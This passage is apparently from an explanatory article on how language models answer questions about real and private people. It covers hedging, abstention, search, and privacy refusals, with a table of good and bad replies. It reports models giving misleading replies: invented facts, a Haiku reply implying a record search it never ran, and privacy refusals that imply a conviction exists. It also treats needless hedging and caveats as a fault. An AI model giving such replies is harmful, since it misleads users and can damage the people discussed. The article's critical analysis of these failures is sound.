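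Too much hedging is also a problem. If every sentence in a biography begins with "I believe", the reader cannot tell that the model learned the person's employer from hundreds of pages but made up the birthday. OpenAI's 2025 guidance treats empty hedging as a fault. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, a reply that says only that the reason is hard to know is a violation. The better reply gives the reported motives and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI also announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats. The announcement gives no figures, and such a change could easily remove some caveats that readers need.

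A model can attach its doubt to the specific claim it is unsure of, as in "She works on protein folding at Leeds, but I don't know where she did her doctorate." But ordinary expressions of doubt are imprecise. "I think she was born in 1961" could mean a probability of 55% or 90%, and someone filling in a form might want to know which. OpenAI's guidance lets a model give a percentage when the user asks for one, but the percentages models give on obscure subjects have often been far too high.

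Asking for more details instead of abstaining is sensible when a model has information about several people with the same name. If it has no information about any of them, learning that the person is a pharmacist in Leeds will not help. Asking "Which one do you mean?" then leads the user to expect that a good description will produce an answer, and encourages them to share someone else's personal details for no purpose. Details do help when they contain the answer. A user who pastes in a colleague's CV can reasonably ask where the colleague studied, and OpenAI allows models to work with personal information that users supply, such as the names and phone numbers in an alumni directory.

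Search is the best answer to the complaint that abstention is unhelpful, and many assistants can now do it. OpenAI asks models to use a tool to gather more information when they lack confidence, and to cite sources for personal data when possible. A citation is not enough by itself, as the German doctor's case showed, because the cited page may be about someone else. Before using a page, the model should check that something besides the name matches, such as an employer or a town, and tell the user what matched. If only the name matches, the model should say that the page may be about someone else. If such a page is about a crime, even that reply is risky, so the model should usually leave the page out.

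Search also makes the privacy rule the most important one. A model working from memory rarely has a private citizen's address, so "I don't know" is usually a truthful answer. A model with a browser might find the address in a minute, and then only the privacy rule prevents disclosure.

### "I don't know" and "I won't say"

A model may decline to answer a question about a person because it has no reliable answer, or because it is withholding, on privacy grounds, an answer it has or could get. Many tests count both as abstentions. Gemma 4's high abstention rate on real people in Brzezinka's study, for example, could reflect ignorance, reluctance to discuss people, or both.

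A model that has no information about a person can mislead users by citing her privacy, even if it says nothing false about her. Suppose a landlord asks whether an applicant has a criminal record, and the model, knowing nothing about her, replies, "I can't share that, to protect her privacy." The landlord will probably conclude that there is something to share, which may harm her nearly as much as an accusation would.

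When asked about a private individual's criminal record, a model should describe its policy without describing the person: "I don't look into private individuals' criminal records, whoever they are, so you shouldn't read anything into this." The model can truthfully give this reply about everyone. If it said "I won't say" only when it had the information, every refusal would reveal that the information exists, and an applicant with an old conviction would get a different reply from one without. Claiming ignorance in both cases would hide the difference, but the model would be lying in one of them.

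This matters mainly for models that can search. A model that relies on memory will almost never have reliable information about a private citizen's convictions, so "I don't know" is a simpler and accurate answer.

"I have no record of her" sounds like the result of a database search, but a model without web access has searched nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar wording when it told a user that it could not find a record of Michael Batkin. A reader could infer that no such person exists. A parent might mistake "I have no record of any conviction" for a clean background check and hire a childminder because of it. "I can't tell you whether she has any convictions" avoids both readings.

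### Five requests

The replies in this table are for a model that cannot search the web.

| Request | A good reply | A bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| What year was Marie Curie born? | "1867." | "I believe it was around 1867, but I could be wrong, so please check." |
| What is the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation? | "I don't know the exact title. He did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, so its library catalogue should have it." | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning." |
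| How did my councillor vote on closing the library? (The user gives her name and town.) | "I don't know how she voted. The council's minutes may show it, and I can go through them if you paste them here." | "She voted against the closure because of its effect on families." |
| What was my neighbour convicted of? (The user gives his full name.) | "I don't have any information about him, so I can't tell you whether he has ever been convicted of anything." | "I can't discuss his convictions, to protect his privacy." |
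| Who is Wei Zhang? | "Many people have that name, including a mathematician at MIT. Do you mean him or someone else?" | "Wei Zhang is a mathematician at MIT", followed by a full biography. |

The bad reply about Curie is correct but hedges unnecessarily, which is a minor fault. It sends the user to check a fact that the model reliably gets right. It also makes "I believe" less informative when the model later uses it because it is actually uncertain. In OpenAI's hash example, unneeded hedging is also a minor issue.

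The good reply about Kalai is right only for a model that has learned where he studied. ChatGPT had learned this, but DeepSeek and Llama named the wrong universities, so they should have left the university out and suggested Kalai's web page. No fixed script suits every model, which is one reason developers have to tailor training to what each model has learned. If the user only wants a rough idea of the subject, the model could add that it was probably machine learning theory, without presenting this as a title.

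A councillor is a public official, and her votes in open session are public business, so a model should not cite her privacy as a reason to withhold them. But the model probably hasn't learned how she voted. The question has only two likely answers, so a guess will be right about half the time, and an invented motive would make that guess look like knowledge. The model should not infer her vote from her party, because local politicians sometimes break with their parties and a voter might punish her for something she did not do. A model that can search should look for the minutes. Many councils record only the result of a vote. If hers does, the model should report the result and add that the minutes do not show who voted which way.

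The question about the neighbour assumes a conviction that may not exist. To answer "What was he convicted of?" directly, a model has to invent a crime, and if it cites privacy, it appears to confirm one. It also has no basis for saying "He has never been convicted", though that would be kinder. "I think it may have been assault" is hardly better than "It was assault", because the listener will remember the assault and may forget the hedge. OpenAI ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident one, which is clearly right for a birth year but makes little difference here. If the user seems afraid, the model can ask what has happened and suggest contacting the police, without endorsing the rumour.

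A bare name is harder to answer than it looks, because a model could accurately describe a real mathematician to a user who may have meant a dentist. Mentioning the mathematician briefly is still useful, since many users will want him. If the user then replies, "No, he's a dentist in Leeds", a model with no information about the dentist should admit this at once. Asking for the name of the practice would only prolong the exchange.
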